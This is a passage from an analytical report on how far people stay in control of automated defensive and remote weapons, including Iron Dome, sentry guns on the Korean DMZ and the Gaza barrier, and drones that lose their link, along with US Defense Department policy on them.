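where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. A rocket launched at 626 metres a second and 45 degrees would fly 40 km in about 90 seconds. Range depends on the square of the speed, so a 1% error in measuring the speed moves the predicted impact by about 2%, or 800 metres, which may be the distance between a field and a street. The real calculation must also allow for drag and wind, though the computer can correct it as the rocket flies.

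Iron Dome's software compares a rocket's predicted impact point with a map of protected areas and holds fire if the point is in open ground. *Lessons from the Iron Dome* (Shapir, 2013) gives figures for eight days of fighting in November 2012. Of 1,506 rockets fired at Israel, 152 failed at launch, 875 fell in open areas, 421 were intercepted and 58 hit built-up areas. Excluding the failed launches, the batteries let about 65% of the rockets fall in open ground.

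This is a lot of restraint, but the figures don't show how accurate the sorting was, because some of the 421 might also have landed harmlessly. The restraint is mainly meant to save interceptors, according to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*. Shapir put their price at $40,000 to $50,000 each, and crews sometimes fire two at one rocket. Fewer interceptions also mean less debris, which helps protect people on the ground. An army with very cheap interceptors would have less reason to limit its fire.

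People also decide in advance which places to defend. Shapir cites the developers' estimate that one battery covers about 100 square kilometres, while CSIS gives a maximum of 150, so a country without many batteries has to choose what to protect. The Israeli military at first wanted to use its batteries mainly to defend bases and other strategic sites, but public protests led politicians to order them to towns. In 2017, the head of Israel's air defences told Ynetnews that in a larger war, dense cities and important assets would have priority over open and thinly populated areas.

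### What Iron Dome's operators still decide

According to Defense Update's trade-press article *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*, the computer evaluates more than 800 possible interceptions for each target within a few seconds. It rules out those that would violate a no-fire zone, looks for ones that limit collateral damage and endanger no friendly aircraft, and proposes the best. It then waits for an operator's permission before launching. The operator can approve the plan, pick another, or override the system and assign a particular launcher.

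An officer who intercepted rockets fired at the Israeli resort of Eilat in 2017 told Ynetnews that he had 15 seconds at most and used 14. Because the radar also shows birds and clouds, he checked that the tracks behaved like rockets. He also judged that they threatened the city and asked a technician, who had slightly different data, what he saw. He insisted that the system had no autopilot. Boulanin and Verbruggen say that missile defences such as Iron Dome also have a mode that needs no approval, and that the choice of mode depends on the threat. Both accounts may be right if crews reserve automatic mode for large salvos.

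During the 2026 war with Iran, Israeli officials also said that the software chooses which type of interceptor to use, according to All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona*. This does not establish who approves the launch.

Human approval did little to prevent Iron Dome from wasting missiles in March 2018, when it launched ten interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. Ahronheim (2018) reported in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* that the military had set the system to a very high sensitivity. In *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, Zitun quotes the head of air defence as saying that they had five seconds to decide and took no chances where civilians might be harmed. An officer in doubt will nearly always approve a launch, because a needless salvo costs half a million dollars, while a rocket that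 gets through may kill a family.

Firing an interceptor carries an added risk when a friendly aircraft is nearby. During the fighting of May 2021, an interceptor headed for an Israeli F-15, and the crew on the ground ordered it to self-destruct seconds before impact, according to Shoval (2021), in *Iron Dome missile almost hit Israeli F-15 during Gaza conflict*. The Jerusalem Post's *Iron Dome missile almost hit IAF aircraft during Gaza operation* adds that fragments reportedly damaged the jet. The abort order probably saved the jet's crew, but the firing plan's protection for friendly aircraft had already failed. The War Zone's *Israel Admits Iron Dome Battery Shot Down One Of Its Own Drones* reported that Iron Dome also hit an Israeli Skylark drone in the same conflict.

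### Guns that defend bases

Critics cited by Shapir say Iron Dome cannot stop rockets and mortar shells fired from less than five to seven kilometres away. The U.S. Army used the Centurion, a land-based version of the Phalanx gun, against such short-range fire to protect the Green Zone, the fortified government district in Baghdad.

A gun that fires thousands of rounds a minute over a city needs different ammunition from a gun on a ship. The standard naval round is a solid piece of metal that can travel 5.5 km before it comes down. The land-based gun fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air if they miss, so mostly small fragments reach the ground. Some rounds may fail to explode. A four-second burst at 75 rounds a second is 300 rounds, so if one in a hundred failed, three live shells would fall on the city.

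The stops that keep a naval Phalanx from hitting its own ship can also be used on a base, to block sectors that contain a control tower or a tall building. Each blocked sector leaves a gap that another gun has to cover. Aircraft are harder to protect because they move, but the base's controllers usually know when a helicopter is due and can have the gun hold fire while it passes. The target profile also helps to exclude helicopters, because a mortar shell drops steeply at perhaps 200 metres a second, which no helicopter does.

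A person often has time to approve firing. Using the same formula as for rockets, a shell fired from 4 km away at 45 degrees is in the air for about 29 seconds and is within the gun's effective range of 1.5 km for roughly the last nine. This leaves around 20 seconds to detect the shell, check for friendly aircraft and approve the burst, which is more than a ship's crew has against a supersonic missile. A rocket fired from nearby on a flat path leaves much less time. The calculation shows only that armies could require this approval, and they publish little about how often they do.

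### Active protection systems on vehicles

A person cannot approve each interception on a tank, because the whole engagement may last a fraction of a second. All 17 active protection systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen examined can detect, track, select and engage a projectile without a person. The crew decides whether to turn the system on. After that, the main technical limit is the target profile, which works much like that of the Phalanx.

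The greatest danger is to people standing nearby, because many systems destroy the incoming weapon close to the vehicle, with an explosive charge or something like a shotgun blast. Infantry often walk beside tanks, particularly in towns, where the tank gives them cover and they keep attackers away from it. A commander can order soldiers to stay outside a danger zone, but they then lose their cover, and civilians nearby won't have received the order. The commander can instead switch the system off when soldiers come close, but the tank then loses its protection.

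The danger to nearby soldiers depends partly on which directions the system covers. The Soviet Drozd, the first system in service, protected only a 60-degree sector in front of the turret, so the crew had to turn the turret towards a threat. The narrow coverage was a weakness in combat, but it left soldiers behind the tank out of the line of fire. A system that protects the tank on every side leaves them no such safe place. Electronic countermeasures, which jam or mislead guided missiles, produce no blast near the tank, but they don't work against unguided rockets.

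Israel used its Trophy system in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without civilian casualties. This is encouraging, but it comes from one conflict, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found little public information on the rules for using these systems. When Trophy is on an unmanned vehicle, it reportedly shuts down if the vehicle loses contact with its operator. This leaves the vehicle unprotected, but it protects people nearby from a weapon that no one can switch off.

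### Drones and the pressure to fire first

Many attack drones are slow enough for a person to examine one at a time, so the main argument for automatic fire against them is that too many may arrive at once. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cross a zone five kilometres deep. If an operator needs ten seconds to check and approve each target, one operator can handle ten drones in that time. Thirty drones arriving together would require three operators, or one who approves the whole group at once.

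Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the head of the U.S. Army's missile defence command, made this case in August 2025 in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He said he wants defences that can identify a threat and select the right weapon by themselves, and promised to "push the boundaries" because swarms will soon overwhelm present defences. The article describes the aim as shooting down drones without having to involve a human. This was a goal, and Gainey put more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people than on autonomy. More people would also ease the shortage in the example above without removing human approval.

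The U.S. Marine Corps already trains with the Marine Air Defense Integrated System (MADIS), a vehicle-mounted counter-drone defence. It finds and tracks drones with radar and cameras faster than a person could, and can then jam them, launch a Stinger missile or fire a 30-millimetre gun. In March 2025, the arms company Anduril won a $200 million contract to make MADIS more autonomous and add a small drone that hunts other drones. Defense One does not say whether a Marine has to approve each shot. Automatic tracking would be possible either way, because the turret can keep its gun on a target while it waits for permission.

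The danger of skipping that permission depends partly on the weapon. Jamming a friendly drone by mistake may bring it down, but a gun's shells can land in a nearby village, and a heat-seeking missile can follow a friendly helicopter. An army could therefore let the system jam by itself but require a person to approve firing the gun or the missile.

Interceptor drones can leave more room for human judgement. They fly more slowly than missiles, and a pilot can watch through a camera, compare the target with known friendly drones and turn away. Some Ukrainian crews steer the interceptor by hand and leave only the final approach to software. Under the ICRC's definition, an interceptor used this way is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has already chosen the target. If a commander instead launches twenty interceptors into a swarm and lets them pick their own targets, they are autonomous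 weapons, and their cameras help prevent mistakes only if someone has time to watch the footage.

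## What keeps a person in charge of a sentry gun?

A missile flying at a ship is a military object whoever launched it, so speed and heading are usually enough to justify shooting it down. Sentry guns target people. Someone walking towards a border fence may be an infiltrator, a farmer, a defector or a soldier who wants to surrender, and all of them walk at about the same speed and give off about the same heat. A person's status can also change in a second if he drops his rifle or is wounded.

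Sentry gun operators have far more time to decide than missile defence crews. South Korea's SGR-A1 can reportedly detect a person 3.2 km away by day, and its machine gun reaches about 800 metres. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second needs about 27 minutes to get from detection range to firing range, and someone running at 5 metres a second needs eight. At night the sensors reach only half as far, but the runner still needs almost three minutes. Hills, trees and fog shorten these times, but a soldier can normally still look at the camera picture, call out a warning and wait for an answer. The best argument for automatic fire at sea, that people can't react in time, therefore mostly doesn't apply to sentry guns.

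### South Korea's SGR-A1

Samsung Techwin developed the SGR-A1 sentry gun to watch the demilitarised zone (DMZ), a buffer strip about 250 km long between the two Koreas. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), an essay in favour of the gun, lists its equipment as low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and pattern-recognition software. The gun can give a spoken warning, and the software can reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

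According to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008), South Korea halted a plan to replace guards along parts of the DMZ with sensors and armed robots after a year-long test, because the sensors could not reliably detect people trying to cross. The article does not name the robot model, though Samsung was one of the contractors.

Accounts conflict on whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. In 2007 the head of Samsung's design team, Myung Ho Yoo, told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) that a human should make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green infers from the word "should" that the robot was able to make that decision, but one word is weak evidence. Human Rights Watch (2012), however, quotes the IEEE's journal as saying explicitly that the robot had an automatic mode. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2008), a study for the U.S. Navy's research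 office, also lists "autonomous firing of its weapon" among the South Korean system's abilities, but gives no source.

Samsung told Popular Science in 2007 that a person had to engage a key before pressing the fire button, and a spokesman said in 2010 that the robots could not automatically fire at what they detected. Velez-Green points out that several well-known news outlets reported an autonomous function, but their reports add little if they were repeating the 2007 article. He also argues that neither Samsung nor South Korea could have admitted to such a function, given the bad publicity. That is a reason to discount the denials, but it is not evidence that the function existed. The two accounts could both be true if an early version had an automatic mode that Samsung removed or disabled before the army's trials.

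In the army's description, a person gives the order to fire. Army Technology, a trade news site, reported in 2010 that troops had begun testing the robots that June at a guard post on the southern side of the DMZ. The robot alerts a command centre, and an operator tries to identify the intruder by video and loudspeaker. If that fails, the operator can order the robot to fire its machine gun or grenade launcher. The operator may therefore treat an intruder as a threat for not answering, even if he is deaf, frightened or too far away to hear. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that each gun needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

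Boulanin and Verbruggen also say that South Korea never fielded its sentry guns in the DMZ, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons there. This is hard to reconcile with a military official's statement that the trial took place inside the zone. The official's account is more specific, while Boulanin and Verbruggen seem to infer the guns' absence from the prohibition. But a short trial may not count as fielding, so both accounts could be true. The SGR-A1 was out of service by 2017.

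### The Super aEgis II

DODAAM's Super aEgis II can fire by itself. Army Guide's catalogue entry, *Super aEgis II Robot*, lists both manual and autonomous firing "with Safety". The turret can carry a 12.7-millimetre machine gun, a grenade launcher or small anti-aircraft missiles. Its colour camera, thermal sensor and laser rangefinder can detect a person at 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* reports that it can detect and fire at people 3 km away, but DODAAM's 3 km figure is for detection only.

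The turret can reportedly also sense explosives under a person's outer clothing, and DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. These features would give the computer more information than heat and movement alone, but they would not solve the main problem, since a defecting soldier wears an enemy uniform and a civilian wears no uniform.

The original gun would challenge an intruder through a speech interface and then, if necessary, shoot. Boulanin and Verbruggen's account of how worried customers led DODAAM to add a password rests on a single press article from 2015. Asian Scientist Magazine's *Hello, World! Meet 10 Made-In-Asia Robots* (2017) confirms the password and says that engineers added it to allay fears that the gun would engage without warning, but does not mention customers. There is therefore fairly good evidence for the password, but weaker evidence for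 the plausible account of why DODAAM added it. The statement that every user chose the password mode comes from DODAAM, which has an interest in reassuring people.

The password protects people only if the operator has to enter it for each engagement. If he can enter it at the start of a watch and leave the gun unlocked, the only remaining safeguard is the manual firing command. StrategyPage (2020) reported that DODAAM can also modify most of the safeguards at a customer's request, so that the software detects a person and then fires the machine gun.

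DODAAM and the South Korean military have tested the Super aEgis II extensively in autonomous mode, according to StrategyPage. DODAAM has reportedly exported the gun to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it guards air bases and other important sites. People have entered the prohibited areas around exported guns a few times, but it is unclear whether any Super aEgis II has ever shot someone in automatic mode.

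### The stations on the Gaza barrier

Israel began installing remotely operated machine guns along its roughly 60 km boundary with Gaza in 2007. The state-owned company Rafael made the guns and sold the system as Sentry Tech. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* describes guns in pillboxes under folding shields, connected to an operator by fibre-optic cable. Sensors on the ground and in aircraft report movement, and soldiers in a control room examine the pictures. Human Rights Watch gives the guns' calibre as 12.7 millimetres and their range as up to 1.5 km, while Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives the calibre as 7.62 millimetres.

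Early coverage made Sentry Tech sound more autonomous than it was. The Dish's blog post *Robot Guns* (2007) quotes the trade paper Defense News as writing that Israel was creating "automated kill zones", but the same passage explains that operators push a button to fire once someone has verified and authorised the target. Boulanin and Verbruggen likewise found that Sentry Tech could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control.

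It was less certain that this would last. An Israeli division commander told Defense News that the army would have to keep a person in the loop "at least in the initial phases of deployment". About nine years into the deployment, Harris (2016), reporting for the American broadcaster NPR, visited a spot on the fence where soldiers in an observation room still controlled both the camera and the machine gun.

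The operator who fires a sentry gun may not be the person who chooses the target. In 2010 Socialist Viewpoint, a partisan magazine, relayed the newspaper Haaretz's account of a Sentry Tech control room. The operators were young women who aimed with a joystick and heard the shot through microphones on the tower. None had failed to shoot a Palestinian whom the army had labelled "incriminated". If someone else applies that label, the operator may be closer to carrying out an order than to judging a target.

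Israel has since bought smaller weapons for use well beyond the barrier. The Jerusalem Post reported that the defence ministry had bought the SMASH Hopper, a 15-kilogram remote-controlled station that scans for and detects targets automatically while its operator stays at a safe distance. It can be mounted on light vehicles and robots as well as fixed posts. If an army moves such a gun into a town, there is no longer a fence to keep most people away from it.

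### Wiring, software and orders

The requirement for a human decision is hardest to remove when it is built into the hardware. If the firing current has to pass through a switch that only a person can close, no software change can fire the gun while the switch is open. A technician would have to rebuild the circuit to remove this limit, though the crew can still defeat it by leaving the switch closed. An army can remove a software limit, such as a password or a choice of modes, by changing a setting or installing an update. If the limit is only an order, a commander can withdraw it over the radio.

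Remote control makes it less likely that hardware will prevent a sentry gun from firing without a person. An electrical signal fires the gun because nobody is there to pull the trigger, and a computer can send that signal as easily as an operator's button can. A computer that can detect, track and aim needs little more than permission to fire, unless the designers have kept the firing circuit separate.

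| Gun | The human step | What it would take to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGR-A1 | A key and a fire button, according to Samsung | New wiring if the key breaks the firing circuit, new software if it only sends a signal |
| Super aEgis II | A password and a manual firing command | Another mode, or a request to DODAAM |
| Gaza stations | A button that an operator pushes after authorisation | New orders, and any software the guns lack for firing alone |

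Only the Super aEgis II's safeguard is well documented, and it is in software that DODAAM designed to be adjustable. Samsung's key could be a hardware limit, but the descriptions of it are too brief to tell. TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* cites experts who suggested that an operator could hack Samsung's robot so that it makes its own decisions, which would be possible only if the limit were in software. For the Gaza stations, the commander's remark suggests he saw the human role as a policy the army could revise.

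A gun can look the same in every mode, so even a demonstration would show a visitor only the mode the owner had chosen that day.

### The argument from the closed zone

Supporters of letting a sentry gun fire automatically usually argue that nobody innocent would be in front of it. Defense Industry Daily quotes a senior Israeli official: "Nobody has any business approaching our border fence." Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a legal version of the argument, under which automatic fire is acceptable if one can reasonably assume that no civilians are present and the circumstances make force proportionate. Their example is the DMZ. Opponents reply that automatic fire is always unlawful for a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers or weigh the harm to each.

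Velez-Green makes the fullest case, arguing that the DMZ is so heavily fortified that it contains no civilians, and that most North Korean refugees go through China and South-East Asia instead. Anyone within range of the gun is therefore presumably a combatant, and Samsung's engineers programmed it to treat any human in the zone as an enemy. He accepts that this would be wrong on the US-Mexico border, where most people who cross are no military threat.

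He wants automatic fire because he thinks it would deter North Korea by making an attack less likely to succeed. Soldiers get tired and frightened, and Seoul is only 35 miles from the border. If North Korea attacked at many points at once, operators who had to approve every shot could not keep up, and a sniper might escape before a shot was approved.

This argument is reasonable for an invasion, but sentry guns spend nearly all their time guarding a border at peace. Suppose four people enter the zone in a quiet year, and three of them are defectors. A gun that detects people perfectly and fires at all four will wrongly kill the three defectors. Better sensors would not reduce this error, because it comes from assuming that everyone who enters is an enemy.

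The DMZ is almost empty, but the South Korean village of Daeseong-dong lies inside it, and defectors sometimes cross it. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the border at Panmunjom, which is also in the zone. North Korean soldiers shot him several times, and South Korean soldiers crawled out to drag him to safety. An automatic gun covering that ground and set to treat every human as an enemy could have fired at the defector, even after he was wounded, and at his rescuers.

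The Gaza barrier fits the argument less well. Socialist Viewpoint describes an unmarked no-go area that reached up to 300 metres into Gaza. A person can't be presumed hostile for crossing an unmarked line. The magazine adds that critics widely condemned the Israeli army for shooting civilians who entered the area. In April 2010, gunfire killed a 21-year-old Palestinian demonstrator and wounded a Maltese activist during protests, but the magazine does not say whether the remote-controlled guns were involved.

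Even a perfectly sealed zone would keep out only civilians. A soldier who attacks across it may be wounded or surrender, and the law then forbids attacking him. The SGR-A1's surrender recognition would help someone who stood facing the camera with his arms raised, but not a man lying on the ground with a broken arm. An attacker who knew about this feature could also raise his hands to get closer. Although soldiers can switch the gun off, one that fires at whoever enters does much the same job as an anti-personnel mine, which most states have banned.

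Velez-Green proposes that a supervisor should be able to stop the gun either by a remote signal or by a switch on the machine itself. He admits that this might not save the first people the gun wrongly targets, because the supervisor probably wouldn't foresee the mistake. Stopping the gun would limit the deaths in a large group, but most people who stray into a border zone come alone or in small groups, so the first burst may hit them all.

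### Warning first, then a human decision

Defenders' better reply to these cases is that a sentry gun can warn an intruder before a person decides whether to shoot. A loudspeaker gives a lost civilian a chance to turn back and a defector a chance to explain himself. The operator can see a white flag, a child or a man who has stopped moving, and can send a patrol instead of shooting. This is practical in most conditions because intruders are detected minutes before they come within firing range.

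But if safety depends on someone listening to the answer, this argument supports only the semi-automatic mode, because in automatic mode nobody has to listen. A supporter of automatic fire could propose keeping human approval in peacetime and switching to automatic only after a mass attack had begun. That would meet much of Velez-Green's concern about deterrence, but the gun would then be in automatic mode while the ground in front of it was filling with wounded soldiers and others trying to surrender.

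Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the operator is rushed or trusts the system too much. Velez-Green expects each operator to monitor several guns from a distant base, so simultaneous alarms would leave less time for each. Human Rights Watch warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, an operator who sees an alert marked "intruder" may look for signs of a threat and overlook signs that the person is lost.

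The orders given to a weapon's operator matter too. In 2022 Israel installed remote-controlled turrets in the West Bank. In *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (Los Angeles Times, 2022), residents of the Al Arub camp said the turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, and a shopkeeper said people there had learned to keep their doors and windows shut. The turrets were under human control throughout, but this did not protect the people who stayed indoors.

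## What may a remote-controlled weapon do when it loses contact with its operator?

The guns on the Gaza barrier are connected to their operators by fibre-optic cable, which somebody would have to break to cut them off. Most armed drones, ground robots and uncrewed boats depend on radio, which an enemy can jam from kilometres away. Their designers therefore have to decide in advance what the weapon will do when its operator can no longer see through its camera or tell it to stop. If it abandons its mission, anyone with a good jammer can defeat it, but if it goes on to attack, nobody can call the attack off.

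### The chain from operator to weapon

A camera on the weapon sends video to the operator, either directly or through a relay such as a satellite or drone, and the operator sends commands back. Either link can fail separately. An operator who loses the video can still order the weapon to stop, though without seeing what it is doing, while one who loses the command link can only watch. A poor link can be worse than none if the operator doesn't notice that the picture is late. If the picture is two seconds old, a vehicle driving at 50 km/h has already moved 28 metres from where it appears on the screen.

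Remote weapon stations on crewed vehicles mostly avoid this problem. The station is a machine gun or grenade launcher on the roof, connected by a few metres of cable to an operator inside with a screen and a joystick, so there is no radio link to jam. If an army puts the same station on an uncrewed ground robot or boat, radio has to replace part of the cable.

A remote-controlled weapon does much of its work automatically. Motors keep the gun or camera steady while the vehicle moves, an autopilot steers between points on a route, and tracking software keeps a chosen object in the centre of the picture. These functions run on the weapon itself, so they usually continue when the link to the operator fails. But the operator needs the link to choose the target, decide whether to fire and call off the attack.

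Satellite navigation uses a different signal from the operator's link, but an enemy can jam both. A Ukrainian defence adviser warned that Russia's Geran attack drones can now navigate by stored images of the terrain (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). Stored images help a drone find its way without satellites, but they don't let anyone supervise the attack.

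### The programmed responses

A weapon typically treats the link as lost once it has received no valid message for a set time. If that time is very short, the weapon abandons its task at every brief interruption. If it is long, the weapon keeps acting on old orders. What happens next depends on the programme:

| Response | Where it makes sense | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hover, circle or stop | Small drones, ground robots, boats | The machine runs out of power or the enemy captures it |
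| Return to a set point | Drones that still know their position | It leads the enemy to its crew or brings a live warhead home |
| Land | Small drones over friendly ground | It leaves explosives where a passer-by may find them |
| Continue the route | Reconnaissance and long-range drones | Conditions along the route have changed since someone planned it |
| Make the weapon safe | Anything that carries a gun or missiles | The vehicle can't defend itself |
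| Finish the attack | One-way drones close to a chosen target | Nobody can call it off |

Designers can combine these responses, so that a ground robot stops and also makes its gun safe. A gun is fairly easy to make safe, because it can be designed to need a continuous signal from the operator to fire. A one-way attack drone is harder to make safe, because it carries its warhead into the target and has to come down somewhere. If it breaks off a few seconds before hitting a tank, it may crash into a house instead. There can therefore be a safety reason, as well as a military one, for finishing the attack.

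An enemy who knows a weapon's lost-link programme can exploit it. In Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" describes jamming Russian drones. Some fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. By switching the jamming on and off, his unit can hold a drone in one area until it runs out of fuel. He also describes sending a drone false commands while posing as its operator. False commands are more dangerous than jamming in one respect, because the drone still has a link and so its lost-link programme does not start. Encryption and checks on who sent a command are the usual protection.

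The programmed response to lost contact can also fail. In September 2009 the crew of a U.S. Air Force MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, lost control of it over Afghanistan. It flew on towards the border, and the Air Force shot it down.

### The American rule and its current wording

In 2012 the Department of Defense adopted a rule for uncrewed platforms carrying semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Designers had to ensure that, if communications failed or degraded, these weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could still finish an attack on a target the operator had already selected.

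The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive, omits that sentence, but other provisions have much of the same effect. The department still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage" targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. A drone with a mode for finding new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and would generally need approval from senior officials.

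The directive also requires weapons of both kinds to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so has to end the engagement or get further input from the operator. If it has lost contact, it cannot get that input, so it has to end the engagement.

The change is probably small for deliberate designs. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) judges that the essence of the review process is largely the same as in 2012. He led the group that drafted the original directive, and his notes on the most significant changes don't mention the missing sentence. He may have thought the definition made it redundant.

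The omission could matter more for malfunctions. No one intends a drone to select a new target because of a software fault, so the definition alone doesn't cover that case. The 2012 rule addressed it directly by specifying what designers must prevent the weapon from doing when communications failed. The 2023 directive covers it with a general duty to minimise failures, and lists jamming and degraded communications among their causes. But it defines minimising as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, which is a looser standard than a specific prohibition.

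Under the 2023 directive, automatic guns that defend uncrewed boats don't need the senior review if they target only objects and an operator supervises them. Scharre points out that the old directive required people to be near such a weapon, where they could shut it down by hand. On an uncrewed boat, the operator can supervise the gun only while the link works. The directive defines operator supervision as the ability to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even when the weapon fails. To meet that definition, the gun would presumably have to make itself safe once the link was lost, so an enemy could leave the boat defenceless by jamming the link.

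The directive's wording may soon change again. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of Washington Post reporting.

### Thirty seconds or twenty minutes

Suppose a drone operator sees a pickup truck with a machine gun on the back, checks that nobody is near it and marks it as the target, and then the link drops. At 30 metres a second, the drone covers 900 metres if it hits the truck 30 seconds later, and 36 km if it takes 20 minutes. In the second case, the operator was probably looking at the truck through another drone's camera.

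The 2012 rule would have allowed both attacks, because an operator had selected the truck and the rule didn't limit how old that decision could be. Under the 2023 directive, whether the attacks are allowed depends on the time and area the operator intended, but the directive doesn't set numerical limits.

The operator's judgement that nobody was near the truck quickly becomes less reliable. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 45 metres in 30 seconds, so a camera with a reasonably wide view would already have shown nearly everyone who could reach the truck on foot in that time. In 20 minutes, the same person covers 1.8 km. The area from which people could arrive grows with the square of the flight time, so it is 1,600 times larger for a 20-minute flight than for a 30-second one.

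How much this matters depends on the place. Suppose that changes that would have made the operator call off the attack, such as a family walking up to the truck, happen at random, on average once in every period T. The chance that none has happened after time t is

P = e^(−t/T)

Some invented values for T show how much the result varies:

| Place | Average time between such changes | Chance of no change after 30 seconds | Chance of no change after 20 minutes |
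| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty track at night | 2 hours | 99.6% | 85% |
| Village road | 10 minutes | 95% | 14% |
| Busy street | 1 minute | 61% | Almost zero |

On these figures, an attack after 20 minutes on the empty track is less likely to go wrong than one after 30 seconds in the busy street. A time limit alone is therefore a poor safeguard, and an army would also need to limit where the drone may finish an attack without its operator.

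The drone may also hit a different truck. During a 30-second approach, the software can often keep the truck in view the whole way. Over 20 minutes, the truck may pass behind a barn or under trees, and at 50 km/h it could be 17 km away. The software then has to find it again by its appearance. If it attacks the closest match, it is attacking a vehicle that resembles the one the operator chose. The Department of Defense specifies that a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group that an operator has selected. By that definition, the drone has become an autonomous weapon in flight, even though no one changed a setting.

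The comparison with an artillery shell works well for the 30-second attack but badly for the 20-minute one, unless the truck stays where it is. Nobody can recall a shell either, and it may also be in the air for 30 seconds. Some cruise missiles fly for an hour or more. But gunners usually fire at a place, and they can look at it and judge who is there. A drone that follows a truck may explode in a market the operator has never seen, if that is where the truck goes.

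Designers could make the operator's approval expire. The drone would break off its attack if it had not struck within, say, a minute, if the truck left a marked area, or if the tracker lost sight of the truck. This would preserve most of the military value of a short final approach, but an enemy could defeat a longer attack by jamming the link early.

### What Ukraine has fielded

Russian jamming has made short losses of contact common. In August 2026 Business Insider interviewed Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses combat lessons for Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment. *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's summary of the article, reports that many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". A person finds the target and marks it in the drone's camera picture, and the drone can then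 finish the attack if the signal fails.

Another reason for the lock is that a drone can lose contact without being jammed. The Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, communicates with its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. A steep dive can turn the antenna away from the satellite, so the link may fail in the last seconds.

Zhluktenko works in a regiment that flies drones, so his account is good evidence that armed forces are using target lock, but he gives no figures for how many drones have it or how often it hits the right target. He added that all systems now on the battlefield have a human in the loop "to a considerable extent", which leaves room for exceptions. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026), an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, similarly reports that people still fly the drones by hand, while neural networks recognise objects and steer the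 last stretch.

Product descriptions are harder to interpret. Ukraine's defence ministry says the LITAVR drone's guidance system "identifies the target" and steers to it autonomously, which could mean the software chooses the target. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which draws on the same Business Insider article, instead describes the system as identifying a target that someone has already selected. It also mentions the TFL-1, a module that The Fourth Law sells to add target tracking to different drones. The module's availability doesn't show how widely soldiers use it.

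In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with drones in Operation Spiderweb. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. If nobody had marked the individual aircraft, software made the final match between a target profile and an object on the ground. People had still chosen the bases, and a bomber parked on a military airfield is unusually easy to distinguish from civilian objects. Ukraine had reason to advertise the drones' sophistication, but its account is the clearest case here of a lost link leading to something close to onboard target selection.

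Jamming could push armies further in this direction. If a jammer cuts the link 600 metres from the target, a drone flying at 30 metres a second has to track the target for 20 seconds without its operator. If a stronger jammer cuts the link at 6 km, the drone has to fly for 200 seconds without its operator, who may not have seen the target through the camera yet. If so, the software has nothing to track, and the army has to accept that the attack will fail, use another drone to find the target, or let the software look for one.

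### The case for better links

Many Ukrainian units have instead made the link harder to break. A fibre-optic drone trails a thin cable that carries the picture and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The operator can watch until impact and turn the drone away if a child runs into view.

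This is strong evidence against the claim that jamming leaves armies no choice but to automate, though it comes from only one force. The cable adds weight and limits range, and it can snag on a tree or break, so the drone still needs a programme for a lost link. A cable is also impractical for a boat crossing the Black Sea or a drone flying hundreds of kilometres. These weapons can use satellites, relay drones or antennas that are harder to jam, but each can fail too, and Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told the Kyiv Independent that any advantage gained is "temporary".

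Even with a perfect link, Ukraine would have another reason to automate, because it has fewer soldiers than Russia. UNIAN reports that Ukraine sees autonomy as a way to reduce the number of decisions each operator has to make, so that one person might run many drones at once. A fibre-optic link does not help with this if every drone still needs a pilot. An operator with twenty good video feeds could stop any one of the drones, but could not watch them all closely enough to know when to do so.

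## What does the law of armed conflict require of these weapons?

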